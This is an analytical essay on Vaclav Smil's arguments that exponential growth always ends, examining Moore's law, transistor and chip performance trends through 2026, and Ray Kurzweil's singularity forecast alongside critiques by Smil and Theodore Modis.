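# Vaclav Smil's critique of exponential extrapolation, Moore's law and the singularity

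## Smil's case that exponential growth always ends

Vaclav Smil is a Czech-born Canadian scientist, long at the University of Manitoba, who writes about energy, the environment and the history of technology. For about two decades he has argued that forecasters of technical progress repeatedly assume fast growth will continue at the same percentage rate, and so predict futures that are physically or economically impossible. He criticizes the habit of treating Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles about every two years, as a guide to technology in general. He also criticizes the idea of the singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a time around 2045 when machine intelligence would make change too fast and deep to foresee. Both criticisms rest on his broader claim that exponential growth of every kind eventually ends.

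Smil argues most fully that exponential growth always ends in *Growth: From Microorganisms to Megacities* (2019), a book of more than 600 pages that covers subjects from bacteria to empires. He makes the case more briefly in *Moore's Curse*, an IEEE Spectrum column on microchips and other technologies, and in *The Paradox of Growth*, an essay published in Scientific American when the book came out. His earlier review essay, *Limits to Growth Revisited* (2005), contains much of the same reasoning, and his recent book *Speed* continues it. In a Guardian interview quoted by Roughly Daily, Smil said that the material in *Growth* "all shares one crystal clarity: that growth must come to an end".

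### Three formulas for growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

N = N0·e^(rt)

Here N0 is the starting quantity, t is the time elapsed, r is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The quantity doubles at a regular interval that depends only on the growth rate. The opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) gives a rule of thumb that the doubling time is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so money earning 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years.

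In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises:

N = C/(T − t)

C is a constant and T a fixed date. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity at T, so no physical quantity can follow it all the way to that date. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population has essentially this form.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K built in:

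N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

The date t0 is the midpoint, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and its absolute growth begins to slow. The curve assumes that growth is proportional to the level already reached multiplied by the room still left, an assumption that Marchetti (1985) takes from biology in *Action Curves and Clockwork Geniuses*. For a quantity N with ceiling K, the growth per unit of time is rN(1 − N/K). While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the quantity grows at nearly the full rate r. As N nears K, the bracket approaches zero, so growth slows toward zero.

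That bracket is also why early data cannot separate an S-curve from an exponential. Long before the midpoint, the logistic formula reduces to K·e^(r(t − t0)), which is plain exponential growth. The logistic curve then falls below this matching exponential by exactly the fraction N/K. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it is 10 percent lower, and its growth rate has dropped from, say, 20 percent a year to 18. Ordinary measurement error hides a difference of that size, and a forecaster who does not know the true r will fit a slightly lower one, which absorbs most of the gap. About three doubling times after the 10 percent mark, the logistic curve reaches its midpoint and the exponential forecast is twice as high. After another three, the forecast is about ten times as high.

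### What stops growth

In the preface to *Growth*, Smil writes that most growth processes, "of organisms, artifacts, or complex systems", follow an S-shaped curve. Hely's *S* takes this wording from The New Yorker's profile of Smil. *Growth and civilisation*, by the economist Diane Coyle, quotes a more categorical sentence from the book: "Natural growth taking place on earth is always limited." Smil thus claims that natural growth always has a limit, but only that most growth follows an S-shaped curve. His book also includes bell curves and stretches of linear growth, and his Scientific American essay mentions the "indefinite growth of giant trees", which can keep adding wood for centuries after their growth stops being exponential.

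The book's first chapter covers linear and exponential growth, then "confined growth patterns". According to Frank Kaminski's review for Resilience, *Growth by Vaclav Smil* (2019), the chapter describes a common mistake: people fail to see that exponential growth is temporary, which feeds both financial bubbles and hopes for new technologies.

For organisms, the cause is simple. *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020) gives the example of a sunflower, which can grow only as far as the light available for photosynthesis allows. Smil generalises from such cases in terms of energy. All growth needs energy, and both the supply and the efficiency of conversion are finite. In *Patterning Slowdown*, Seymour traces this approach to Smil's earlier *General Energetics*, which measures photosynthesis, metabolism and fossil-fuelled machines in common physical units such as watts per square metre.

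Artefacts usually reach a practical limit well before a physical one. Airliners cruise just below the speed of sound because beyond it costs rise faster than benefits, as Dialogue Review's *Faster, faster!* reports from *Speed*. Cars reached their practical cruising speeds in the 1930s, and since then safety and congestion have mattered more than engines. Adoption of a product is limited because no more than 100 percent of people can own one. Mobile phone adoption rose from zero in 1983 to 90 percent in 2002, according to the page of Smil's publisher, Penguin, leaving little room for further growth. Performance trends are harder to interpret. Curtis reports Smil's view that most technologies advance in steps, with a new material or design bringing a burst of improvement followed by a plateau, often a long one. An observer who sees the burst can easily mistake it for the start of an exponential.

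Smil's claim that exponential growth always ends is contested when applied to economies. He points to eroding soils, falling aquifers, lost species and a warming climate, and in the book's coda calls "continuous material growth" impossible. In Scientific American he grants that each unit of output can go on needing less energy and fewer materials, but says that reducing their total use worldwide while output rises "contradicts physical laws". He reasons that some two billion people who will be born by 2050 will need food, shelter and fuel. That is a sensible forecast of demand, but it is not a deduction from physics, and it does not show that economic value, which has no mass, must stop rising when material use does.

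The geographer Pierre Desrochers (2020), in *The Paradoxical Malthusian*, objects to the analogy with organisms. A sunflower cannot create more light, but people can recombine existing devices and turn useless matter into resources, so their limit depends partly on what they know. Desrochers acknowledges that his rebuttal is one-sided, and he relies heavily on authors who wrote before the environmental movement. His objection has force against any fixed K. It shows that invention can raise a ceiling, which makes it harder to find, but not that there is no ceiling.

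### Travel speed, carried forward

The speed of intercontinental travel followed a real trend that someone could have extrapolated too far. In *Moore's Curse* Smil puts a large ocean liner of 1900 at about 35 kilometres per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 885, an average rise of 5.6 percent a year. (This is a continuous rate, the r of the formula; compounded annually, it is 5.7 percent.) At that rate, speed doubles about every twelve and a half years. An analyst extrapolating the trend in 1958 would have predicted that passengers would cross oceans at orbital speed, some 28,000 kilometres per hour, by about 2020. By 2026 the predicted speed would be roughly 39,000, slightly less than a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity. The Boeing 787 in fact cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

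Smil's example works very well as a warning. It is weaker evidence about the shape of growth than it looks, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two rising points, and Smil's rate is based on only two, the speed of a ship and the speed of a jet. Speed rose steeply and then, on Smil's figures, stayed the same, whereas a logistic curve would have levelled off gradually. Concorde carried paying passengers at more than 2,000 kilometres per hour from 1976 to 2003, so the barrier was cost. An analyst looking for a ceiling in 1958 might have thought of orbital speed, but the practical ceiling was about thirty times lower, and nothing in the previous 58 years of data indicated it.

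### Mozart and the trouble with fitting curves

Smil also distrusts the obvious alternative to exponential extrapolation, which is to fit an S-curve and read the ceiling off it. His best example comes from music.

Marchetti, working at a research institute in Austria, had fitted logistic curves to the cumulative output of artists and scientists. He chose a ceiling, expressed each year's running total as a fraction F of it, and plotted log(F/(1 − F)) against time, which turns a true logistic curve into a straight line. Three numbers describe the whole curve, and Marchetti held that a segment of the data was enough to find them, "making the rest of the data determinate". His subjects typically died with 5 to 10 percent of their potential unused. On this view, Mozart had little left to compose when he died at 35. Curtis describes a similar fit in which Mozart had exhausted 91 percent of his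 creativity, but which also implied that he had written 18 works, now lost, as an infant.

Smil fitted four different growth curves to the same catalogue of Mozart's works. All four fit well, but when extended to the age of 50 they give totals ranging from fewer than 800 works to more than 1,300. Closeness of fit is no basis for choosing between them, because the curves diverge only after Mozart's death. Smil accepts that growth curves have some predictive power for repeatable processes that biologists understand, such as the multiplication of bacteria, where many earlier cultures show how the curve ends. No such earlier cases exist for Mozart, for most technologies or for any civilisation.

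In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, the forecaster Theodore Modis (2007) draws on some 40,000 simulated fits to show how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated from partial data. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes that the process is logistic and has already reached its midpoint. Modis adds that every fitting program tends to underestimate the ceiling. He corrected for this when he forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, but ten years later the forecast was still 18 percent too low.

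Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds the same bias in simulations. It can persist even when 30 percent of the curve is visible, and the estimates also vary widely. This is a problem for sceptics at least as much as for enthusiasts, because someone who fits an S-curve to a young technology will tend to predict too early an end to its growth.

Wagenvoort finds a common, somewhat lopsided S-shape across 120 historical technologies and uses it to build forecasts. Their stated ranges held up when he tested them on past data, but the ranges are wide. For the world's solar power in 2050, his central figure is about 80 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), with a 90 percent interval from 13 to 470. Smil's blanket distrust of such forecasts seems too strong given the test results, though an interval whose top is 36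 times its bottom does little to refute him.

Even a peak that has already occurred may not be final. The geologist Marion King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil output would peak around 1970, but his bell-shaped curve also showed it falling to its 1940 level by 2015. Shale drilling reversed the decline instead, and Resilience notes that Smil uses the case as a warning. Modis's defence against such failures is that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that already occurred during the years the data cover. This condition is reasonable for a product competing with similar ones, but for technology over decades it excludes much of what a forecaster most needs to know about, namely methods that nobody has yet used at scale. Patterns that have held for a century can also end. Modis (2019), in *Forecasting energy needs with logistics*, found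 that the world's energy mix since 1965 looks quite different from that of the previous hundred years.

### No date, and the charge of tautology

Taken together, Smil's two warnings imply that growth will end, but they don't show when. People who cite him often overlook this, though he accepts it himself. In the 2005 essay he wrote that even where people can dimly see a great change coming, they are "bound to miss the critical dimensions of timing and intensity". The Soviet Union was sure to collapse, but hardly anyone in 1985 would have named 1991 as the year. Anyone who wants to show that a particular technology is about to stall needs evidence about that technology's own ceiling, and cannot infer it from how sunflowers grow.

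This leaves Smil open to the charge that he has said very little. *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a review in The New Atlantis, opens by noting that economic growth will end when the Sun swallows the Earth in five billion years. It calls the claim that endless growth is impossible on a finite planet "little more than a tautology", since the conclusion follows from the words "endless" and "finite". Such a claim can be premature but never wrong. The review directs this criticism at environmentalists in general. It criticizes Smil himself for redundancy, because he wants limits on growth by the end of the century, when population and the demand for resources will probably be levelling off anyway.

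In his 2005 review of the thirty-year update of *The Limits to Growth*, Smil conceded that exponential growth of material consumption can last only a limited time, but he listed the statement among the book's truisms. He remarked that not even an ardent optimist expects to own television sets equal in mass to the Earth. Such a truism can be of little use because the limit may be very distant. By a rough calculation, a collection that started with one 20-kilogram set and grew at 7 percent a year would need about 78 doublings, or nearly 800 years, to match the Earth's mass.

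His better answer is that the claim becomes informative once it includes a growth rate and a limit. On a logistic curve still far below its ceiling, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by only about one doubling time. A ceiling a thousand times higher therefore delays it by about ten doubling times, which is not long when growth is fast. People in 1958 couldn't have known when airliners would stop getting faster, but they could have calculated that the trend had to break before about 2020 unless passengers were to travel at orbital speed. Such a calculation gives only a latest possible date, often a very late one, but it does rule out the trend continuing past that date. Smil's further claim, that technologies usually level off well short of their physical limits, is not a tautology either, because it could be false and has to be checked case by case.

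Smil can also reply that people ignore in practice the truism that exponential growth ends. In his Scientific American essay, he cites official projections that world output will triple by 2060 and passenger travel will more than triple by 2040, and says no government is planning for a slowdown. The New Atlantis reviewer partly agrees, calling Smil's central point "both obvious and too often ignored". They still disagree about whether growth in resource use will level off by itself soon enough. Smil declines to forecast this, but says major steps are needed before 2100 to keep the biosphere habitable.

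## Smil on Moore's law and the pace of other technologies

Microchips are the hardest case for Smil's view that technologies level off well short of their physical limits, since they have improved faster, and for longer, than almost anything else. He argues that computing is an exception, so its pace shouldn't be used to predict how fast crops, engines or steelmaking will improve. He also argues that computing is itself slowing down. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second holds for only some measures of computing.

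### Slow gains outside computing

In his 2015 IEEE Spectrum column *Moore's Curse*, Smil compared the growth in components per microchip with long-run gains in older technologies. The doubling times below are calculated from his rates.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per microchip | Recent decades | 46% | 18 months |
| US corn yield | Since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
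| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Indoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Outdoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy used per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 years (to halve) |

Most such gains, he concluded, run at 1.5 to 3 percent a year, slower than Moore's law by an order of magnitude.

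These are again continuous rates, which for something as fast as microchips differ noticeably from year-on-year gains. A quantity growing at a continuous 46 percent doubles in 18 months and gains 59 percent from one year to the next. In later work Smil uses 35 percent, which means doubling in 24 months and gaining 41 percent from one year to the next. The later figure is better founded, since *Moore on Moore* quotes Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who made the original prediction, as insisting "I never said 18 months". Even at the lower rate, microchips improved more than ten times as fast as anything else in the table.

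Smil gave more examples in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), a book about failed and overpraised inventions, and in an essay adapted from it for the Wall Street Journal. The best battery of 1900 stored 25 watt-hours per kilogram. The best widely used lithium-ion battery of 2022 stored twelve times as much, a rise of only 2 percent a year. Asian rice harvests grew by 1 percent a year in the first two decades of this century. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of the book in American Affairs, places Smil among a growing number of scientists, scholars and investors who think that digital technology has hidden a slowdown elsewhere.

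Part of the contrast between computing and other technologies comes from the choice of measure. No machine can be more than 100 percent efficient. Doubling every two years would multiply efficiency by 32 in a decade, so any generator that started above about 3 percent would exceed that limit within the decade. Transistors have much more room to shrink, because a smaller one can still switch a current on and off, while a car has to remain big enough for its passengers. These differences explain why computing is exceptional and support Smil's warning against generalising from it.

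Costs can fall faster than efficiencies rise. By Smil's own figures, the installed price of solar power per watt fell by 55 percent between 2010 and 2015 and by 20 percent over the next five years. The continuous rates of decline were 16 percent a year and then 4.5 percent, both outside his usual range. Smil stresses the slowdown, and he has good reason to expect more of it for American homes. Panels make up only about 15 percent of the cost of a home system, so even free panels would leave most of the cost, which goes to labour, permits and other equipment.

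Explosives were briefly another exception. In *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (2022), another IEEE Spectrum column, Smil notes that the tallest skyscrapers became only 2.4 times as tall during the 20th century, but that the destructive power of explosives has risen more than transistor counts have. The warhead of a German V-2 rocket released about 3.5 gigajoules. A Soviet hydrogen bomb released some 60 million times as much in 1961, and nobody has tested a larger one since. Bombs thus outpaced Moore's law for less than two decades because of a new source of energy, then stopped growing more powerful for military and political reasons.

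### Two percent a year is exponential too

In the Wall Street Journal essay, Smil writes that exponential growth "has not taken place" in farming, energy production or transport. By the usual definition this is wrong, or at least his figures do not support it. Growth at a steady annual rate is exponential whether the rate is 2 percent or 35 percent. Income per person that rises by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years and reaches about seven times its starting level in a century.

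An optimist can therefore accept every rate in Smil's table and still expect people to be several times richer in a hundred years. This argument is weaker as a defense of the people Smil criticizes, who promised hypersonic airliners and printed kidneys soon. Their predictions depend more on the speed of growth than on its mathematical form. Doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about a million billion over a century, and no one has found comparable growth in crops or steel.

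### What the patent record adds

Smil also cites a study of patents as evidence that progress in the most basic human activities is not accelerating. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) analysed the text of more than nine million American patents granted between 1840 and 2010. It scored a patent as important if its text differed from patents of the previous five years but resembled those of the next ten. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which thousands of later patents repeated. The top tenth of patents by this score counted as breakthroughs.

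To check their method, the researchers scored about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents, compared with 54 percent when ranked by citations. However, the method put the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

Smil cites results for separate industries, in which breakthroughs in textiles, transport, metals and construction peaked before 1900, and those in petroleum, electrical equipment and plastics peaked before 1950. Only agriculture, medical equipment, and computers and electronics peaked after 1970. This pattern fits his view that computing is unusual, though not unique.

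The totals fit his wider argument less well. Kelly and colleagues find three waves of innovation, in 1870–1880, in 1920–1935 and from 1985 onward. Gold (2019), in *Kellogg's Papanikolaou*, reports that in an earlier version of the study, breakthroughs around 2000 exceeded both previous peaks before falling sharply. The economists regard the latest wave as comparable to the earlier ones, whereas Smil, according to Curtis, considers the half century before the First World War the most innovative period. The economists warn, however, that a surge of software patents could inflate recent scores. A peak in breakthrough patents is also a poor guide to when improvement slows. Cars, for example, became much more efficient after 1973, long after the peak in transport patents.

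### Counting transistors

Smil's second claim, that progress in computing is itself slowing, rests partly on a comparison of two chips. An Intel Xeon processor from 2008 had 1.9 billion transistors. The GC2, a 2018 AI processor from the British company Graphcore, had 23.6 billion. Smil points out that the count would have reached about 60 billion if it had doubled every two years.

Most of the shortfall Smil finds comes from starting with a chip that was well ahead of the long-run trend. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and doubling that number every two years gives 0.85 billion for 2008 and 27 billion for 2018. The 2008 Xeon had more than twice as many transistors as this trend implied, while the 2018 GC2 was only 14 percent below it.

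Smil's earlier figures show how the transistor count got ahead of Moore's law. According to the essay, the highest count rose from 3.1 million in 1993 to 105.9 million in 2013, slightly faster than Moore's law. The second date must be an error for 2003, because the Xeon of 2008 already had 18 times as many transistors. The count therefore rose 18-fold from 2003 to 2008, when doubling every two years would have produced less than a sixfold rise. Growth over the next decade was slower, at one doubling every 33 months, but this mostly offset the earlier, faster growth.

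The table extends the comparison to 2026. Counts are in billions, and both trends assume doubling every two years.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Trend from the 4004 | Trend from the Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Intel Xeon | 1.9 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 2018 | Graphcore GC2 | 23.6 | 27 | 61 |
| 2021 | Apple M1 Max | Over 50 | 77 | 172 |
| 2026 | AMD MI455X (ten dies) | 320 | 437 | 973 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin (two dies) | 336 | 437 | 973 |

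Rubin is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most widely used for AI. Its 336 billion transistors put it about nine months behind the trend from the 4004, a small delay after 55 years. But NVIDIA builds Rubin from two dies, or pieces of silicon, joined by a fast link in one package. Each die has about 168 billion transistors, which is nearly three years behind the trend. AMD lists 320 billion transistors for its MI455X, launched in July 2026, but these are spread over eight computing dies and two more for memory and data traffic, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*.

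Since 2018, the number of transistors per package has doubled about every 25 months, and the number per die, on NVIDIA's figures, about every 34 months. Moore's law originally described a single integrated circuit, so Smil is right that it has slowed. Counting per package is reasonable for measuring how much computing a customer gets in one device. Authors often don't distinguish between the two counts. *Neuromorphic engineering*, for example, cites the rise from 2,300 transistors to 200 billion in a modern GPU as evidence that the law has held.

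An even broader definition of a chip would include the Wafer-Scale Engine, a single piece of silicon that the company Cerebras introduced in 2019. It was 56 times the size of the largest GPU at the time and had 1.2 trillion transistors, about 30 times the trend for that year.

### Miniaturisation in waves

Counting transistors per square millimetre avoids some of this trouble. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest processor for each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Intel and, for the early years, Fairchild, where Moore had worked before. They found that chip area also doubled about every eight years, so counts per chip overstate how fast transistors shrank. The number per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while density doubled every 17 months and then every 33 months.

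Density did not rise smoothly either. Burg and Ausubel found that a sum of two logistic curves, or S-curves, fitted the data better than two stretches of exponential growth. A sum of six fitted better still, even on a statistical test that penalises extra parameters. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. They tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and the use of deep-ultraviolet lasers to print finer patterns in the 1990s. On this account, the long-run exponential is an envelope curve, the trend traced by successive S-curves.

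This supports Smil's description of technology as bursts followed by plateaus, but it also shows how a long exponential trend can continue after each burst ends. The exact number of waves is somewhat uncertain, because the procedure for finding them favoured plateaus and a single manufacturer that introduces new production methods every few years will produce a stepped record anyway.

Burg and Ausubel also drew a larger S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. It levels off after one or possibly two more waves, a projection they call a "speculative leap". Later chips allow a rough check. Their fitted ceiling for the latest wave was about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Rubin's dies are about as large as chipmaking machines can print in one exposure, roughly 860 square millimetres, which implies a density near 200 million. That is 20 times the fitted ceiling, whereas one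 wave has typically brought a tenfold rise. It also implies that density has doubled about every three years since 2013. The comparison mixes makers and types of chip, so it cannot settle whether the projection is right, but miniaturisation clearly continued beyond the latest wave they fitted.

Smil expects Moore's law to end soon for a physical reason. IBM announced a "2-nanometre" chip in 2021, and he calculates that a connection of that width would be only ten silicon atoms across. But "2-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation, not the width of a transistor. At Rubin's density, the average area per transistor is a square about 70 nanometres on a side. Burg and Ausubel cite estimates that put the fundamental physical limits many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing. Heat and cost may stop progress much earlier, which would fit Smil's general view better than his count of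 atoms does.

### Processor speed and AI chips

People also use the name Moore's law more loosely, for the growth of computing power and the fall in its cost, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in *Moore's Law, past and future*. Smil reports that growth in the best processor performance slowed from 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003 to 23 percent between 2003 and 2011 and less than 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. At 4 percent a year, performance takes more than 17 years to double.

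For general-purpose processors, the reason is well understood. As Jones describes in *Economics after Moore's Law*, shrinking a transistor used to make it faster and reduce its power use, which is called Dennard scaling. This stopped working well in the mid-2000s, and higher speeds began to produce too much heat. Designers instead put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A program in which every step depends on the previous one gains little from extra cores, however many transistors the chip has.

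Neural networks make much better use of extra cores. Training or running one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and thousands of those multiplications can run at once. Rubin performs up to 50 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) in a four-bit number format, compared with up to 10 for its predecessor, Blackwell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). A fivefold gain in one generation is far faster than 4 percent a year. Smil's figures may therefore be accurate for the processor in an office computer but of little use for forecasting AI hardware.

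These peak speeds overstate the chips' performance in practice, though. The speed at which a model generates text depends mainly on how fast data can move from memory, which NVIDIA says has improved 2.8 times over Blackwell. Some of the peak speed also comes from less precise arithmetic. AMD's MI455X reaches 40 petaflops with four-bit numbers but only 5 with sixteen-bit ones.

Curtis reports that in *Growth*, Smil expected Moore's law to slow as transistors approached atomic scale, but said that computing power would keep growing rapidly through more specialised chips and photonic and quantum technologies. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction, at the end of his Wall Street Journal essay, that rapid exponential growth in computers "will soon become history". Progress in specialised chips has so far matched the earlier forecast. But some of their gains come from using fewer bits for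 each number, which cannot continue for long. A designer who has cut each number from sixteen bits to four can halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit.

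## Kurzweil's singularity and Smil's objections

Ray Kurzweil's forecast, set out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), depends on engineers continuing to switch to a new computing technology when the current one runs out of room to improve. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, and claims exponential growth only for the envelope curve, the long-run trend across successive technologies. He therefore grants much of Smil's general case. They disagree about how long the envelope can keep rising and what faster computers can do for the rest of the economy.

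### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's central claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that technology improves at an increasing rate because people use each generation of it to build the next and because success attracts money for further work. His main evidence is a chart of computing speed per $1,000 over the 20th century. The chart spans five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar rose by a factor of roughly a hundred trillion, doubling about every two years on average. Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies, so the trend could continue after Moore's law ends.

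Kurzweil dates the singularity by comparing the computing power of machines with that of human brains. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he estimates that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and uses the higher figure. At that rate, ten billion brains would perform 10^26. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces his date of 2045 to a projection of hardware prices. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and about 10^26 by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computers in a year at the later price, the new machines would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains.

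His other date, 2029, is when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. That would take software as well as hardware, and in 2006 Kurzweil expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain, because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Today's language models came from training on text instead, but Kurzweil had offered the brain only as proof that suitable software was possible.

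*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it transforms human life irreversibly. He does not predict that anything will become infinite. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. He was already making this comparison in the first chapter of his 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces. He says that the growth is smooth but its effects are not. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same three doublings starting from 10 million changed daily life.

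Kurzweil's date of 2045, however, requires more than steady exponential growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years means doubling every five months. Kurzweil expected the growth rate to rise, and he had some evidence for this when he wrote. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. But by 2023, when $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second, the figure in Kurzweil's own data was about a hundred times lower. Letters from Prometheus expects only 10^15 or 10^16 by 2045, and 10^19 at most.

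By Kurzweil's arithmetic, each year's new computers would still have a hundred times the capacity of all human brains at 10^19, but only a tenth of it at 10^16. The shortfall rules out his billionfold figure for 2045 unless progress speeds up enormously, but it does not show that machines will fail to surpass people, which also depends on software. Kurzweil has kept the date, and the Cato Institute's review of his 2024 book describes his singularity as a merger of people with AI in about 2045.

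### How computing moved from one technology to the next

The envelope curve has a good record so far. From 1946 to 2009, both the speed of computers and their calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years, from vacuum tubes to microchips. Companies have an incentive to keep such a trend going, so they try to move to a new technology when the old one nears its midpoint. That way, the old one's slowdown coincides with the new one's fastest growth.

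Some of these moves involved no new kind of component. The switch to chips with several cores at first seemed to offer limited gains. Under Amdahl's law, a program that must do 10 percent of its work in sequence can never run more than ten times as fast as it does on one core, however many cores are added. Programmers avoided this limit by dividing up the data instead of the steps. A search engine can give each core its own batch of web pages, so more cores can handle more pages in the same time. Someone extrapolating from the physics of a single processor would have missed these gains.

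Computing has another unusual advantage besides the room transistors have to shrink. Its output is measured in simple steps, and its machines are made of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, so doubling the number of parts can double the number of steps.

Even so, the envelope could flatten for economic reasons. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so each generation of chips needs a bigger market to pay for its factory. If sales stopped growing, companies might not build the next technology even if physics allowed it. Kurzweil accepts that a forecaster may extend an exponential only after checking that new technologies are available and "will not saturate". Extending the envelope therefore assumes continued invention and investment, which its past smoothness cannot guarantee.

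### What Smil objects to

In *Growth*, Smil treats the singularity as nonsense, and Coyle agrees in her review. Technosphere's *Vaclav Smil on Growth* reports that he also rejects the idea that successive logistic curves must add up to continuous growth. This objection matters for Kurzweil's claim because a series of S-curves can slow down if each new one adds less than the last or takes longer to arrive. But Kurzweil needs the series to last only until machines have surpassed people, and Smil gives no reason to think that the overall curve will flatten before then.

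Technosphere replies to Smil that individual artefacts grow differently from the system they make up. Life as a whole has kept spreading for billions of years, even though no organism grows for ever. The comparison shows that a whole can go on growing after its parts have stopped, but it is little evidence of how fast the whole will grow, which is mostly what Kurzweil's forecast is about.

Smil's other main objection is that advances in computing do not bring similar advances in the rest of the economy. The last chapter of his *How the World Really Works* (2022) is subtitled "Between Apocalypse and Singularity", and he accepts neither prospect. Earlier in the book he describes cement, steel, plastics and ammonia as the four pillars of modern civilisation, and writes that "No AI, no apps, and no electronic messages will change that." According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, the world makes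 4.5 billion tonnes of cement and 1.8 billion tonnes of steel a year, but only about 10,000 tonnes of silicon wafers. Making the four materials takes about 17 percent of the world's primary energy.

In *Innovation with grains of salt*, an essay for the Swiss bank Pictet, Smil applies the same argument to Kurzweil's 2024 book. He calls computing the "single most important exception" to the general rule that technical progress has not been accelerating. Large steam turbines still generate most electricity, blast furnaces still make primary steel and gas turbines still power long-haul aircraft, so he considers the world of 2024 "just a version of the world of 1974".

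This rebuts the claim that cheaper computing automatically makes everything else cheaper. Computing improved enormously between 1974 and 2024, but steelmakers kept using blast furnaces. Kurzweil's argument is different. He expects machines to surpass people at research and then transform medicine and manufacturing, which no computer of the past half century could have done. Smil's evidence shows that a lack of computing power did not hold those industries back, but it cannot show what a large supply of expert researchers would do. It does give a reason to expect delay, because furnaces and power stations last for decades and owners rarely scrap them early.

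Smil gives the example of green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with low-carbon electricity. He calculates that making the world's steel and ammonia without carbon emissions in 2050 would take nearly 400 times the green hydrogen produced in 2024. This objection is weaker than it looks, because that growth amounts to one doubling every three years, which is slower than Moore's law. The difficulty is supplying the electricity, equipment and money that each doubling would need.

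Smil's criticism is strongest on medicine, because Kurzweil has made near-term predictions there. Kurzweil expects that between 2029 and 2035, growing older will stop raising the yearly risk of death for diligent people with access to new therapies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2009 he predicted, wrongly, that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. Smil adds that American life expectancy had fallen by 2023 to its lowest level in two decades. He has the wrong year, since the low point came in 2021 and life expectancy had recovered to 78.4 years by 2023, but the record shows nothing like the sudden gains Kurzweil expects. Even if a machine can quickly propose treatments for ageing, testing them in trials still takes years.

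### Modis and the factor of ten

Theodore Modis has tried to estimate when the envelope will bend, which Smil does not do. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from Kurzweil's remark that many technologies are approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to shoot upward. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, since it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the position of the apparent bend depends on how the axes are scaled. He therefore takes the knee to mean the moment when growth starts to have a serious effect on society.

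He then estimates how much growth can remain after that moment. Once an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it, and Modis thinks observers would notice the difference. A trend that still looks exponential can therefore grow at least sevenfold. For the upper limit, he argues that nothing below about 10 percent of its final size can matter much to society, just as a very small seedling may be eaten by rabbits. His historical cases go slightly beyond this limit. American oil production was at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced horses, so it could still grow by a factor of 14. Modis concludes that growth after the knee is roughly tenfold, too little for a singularity.

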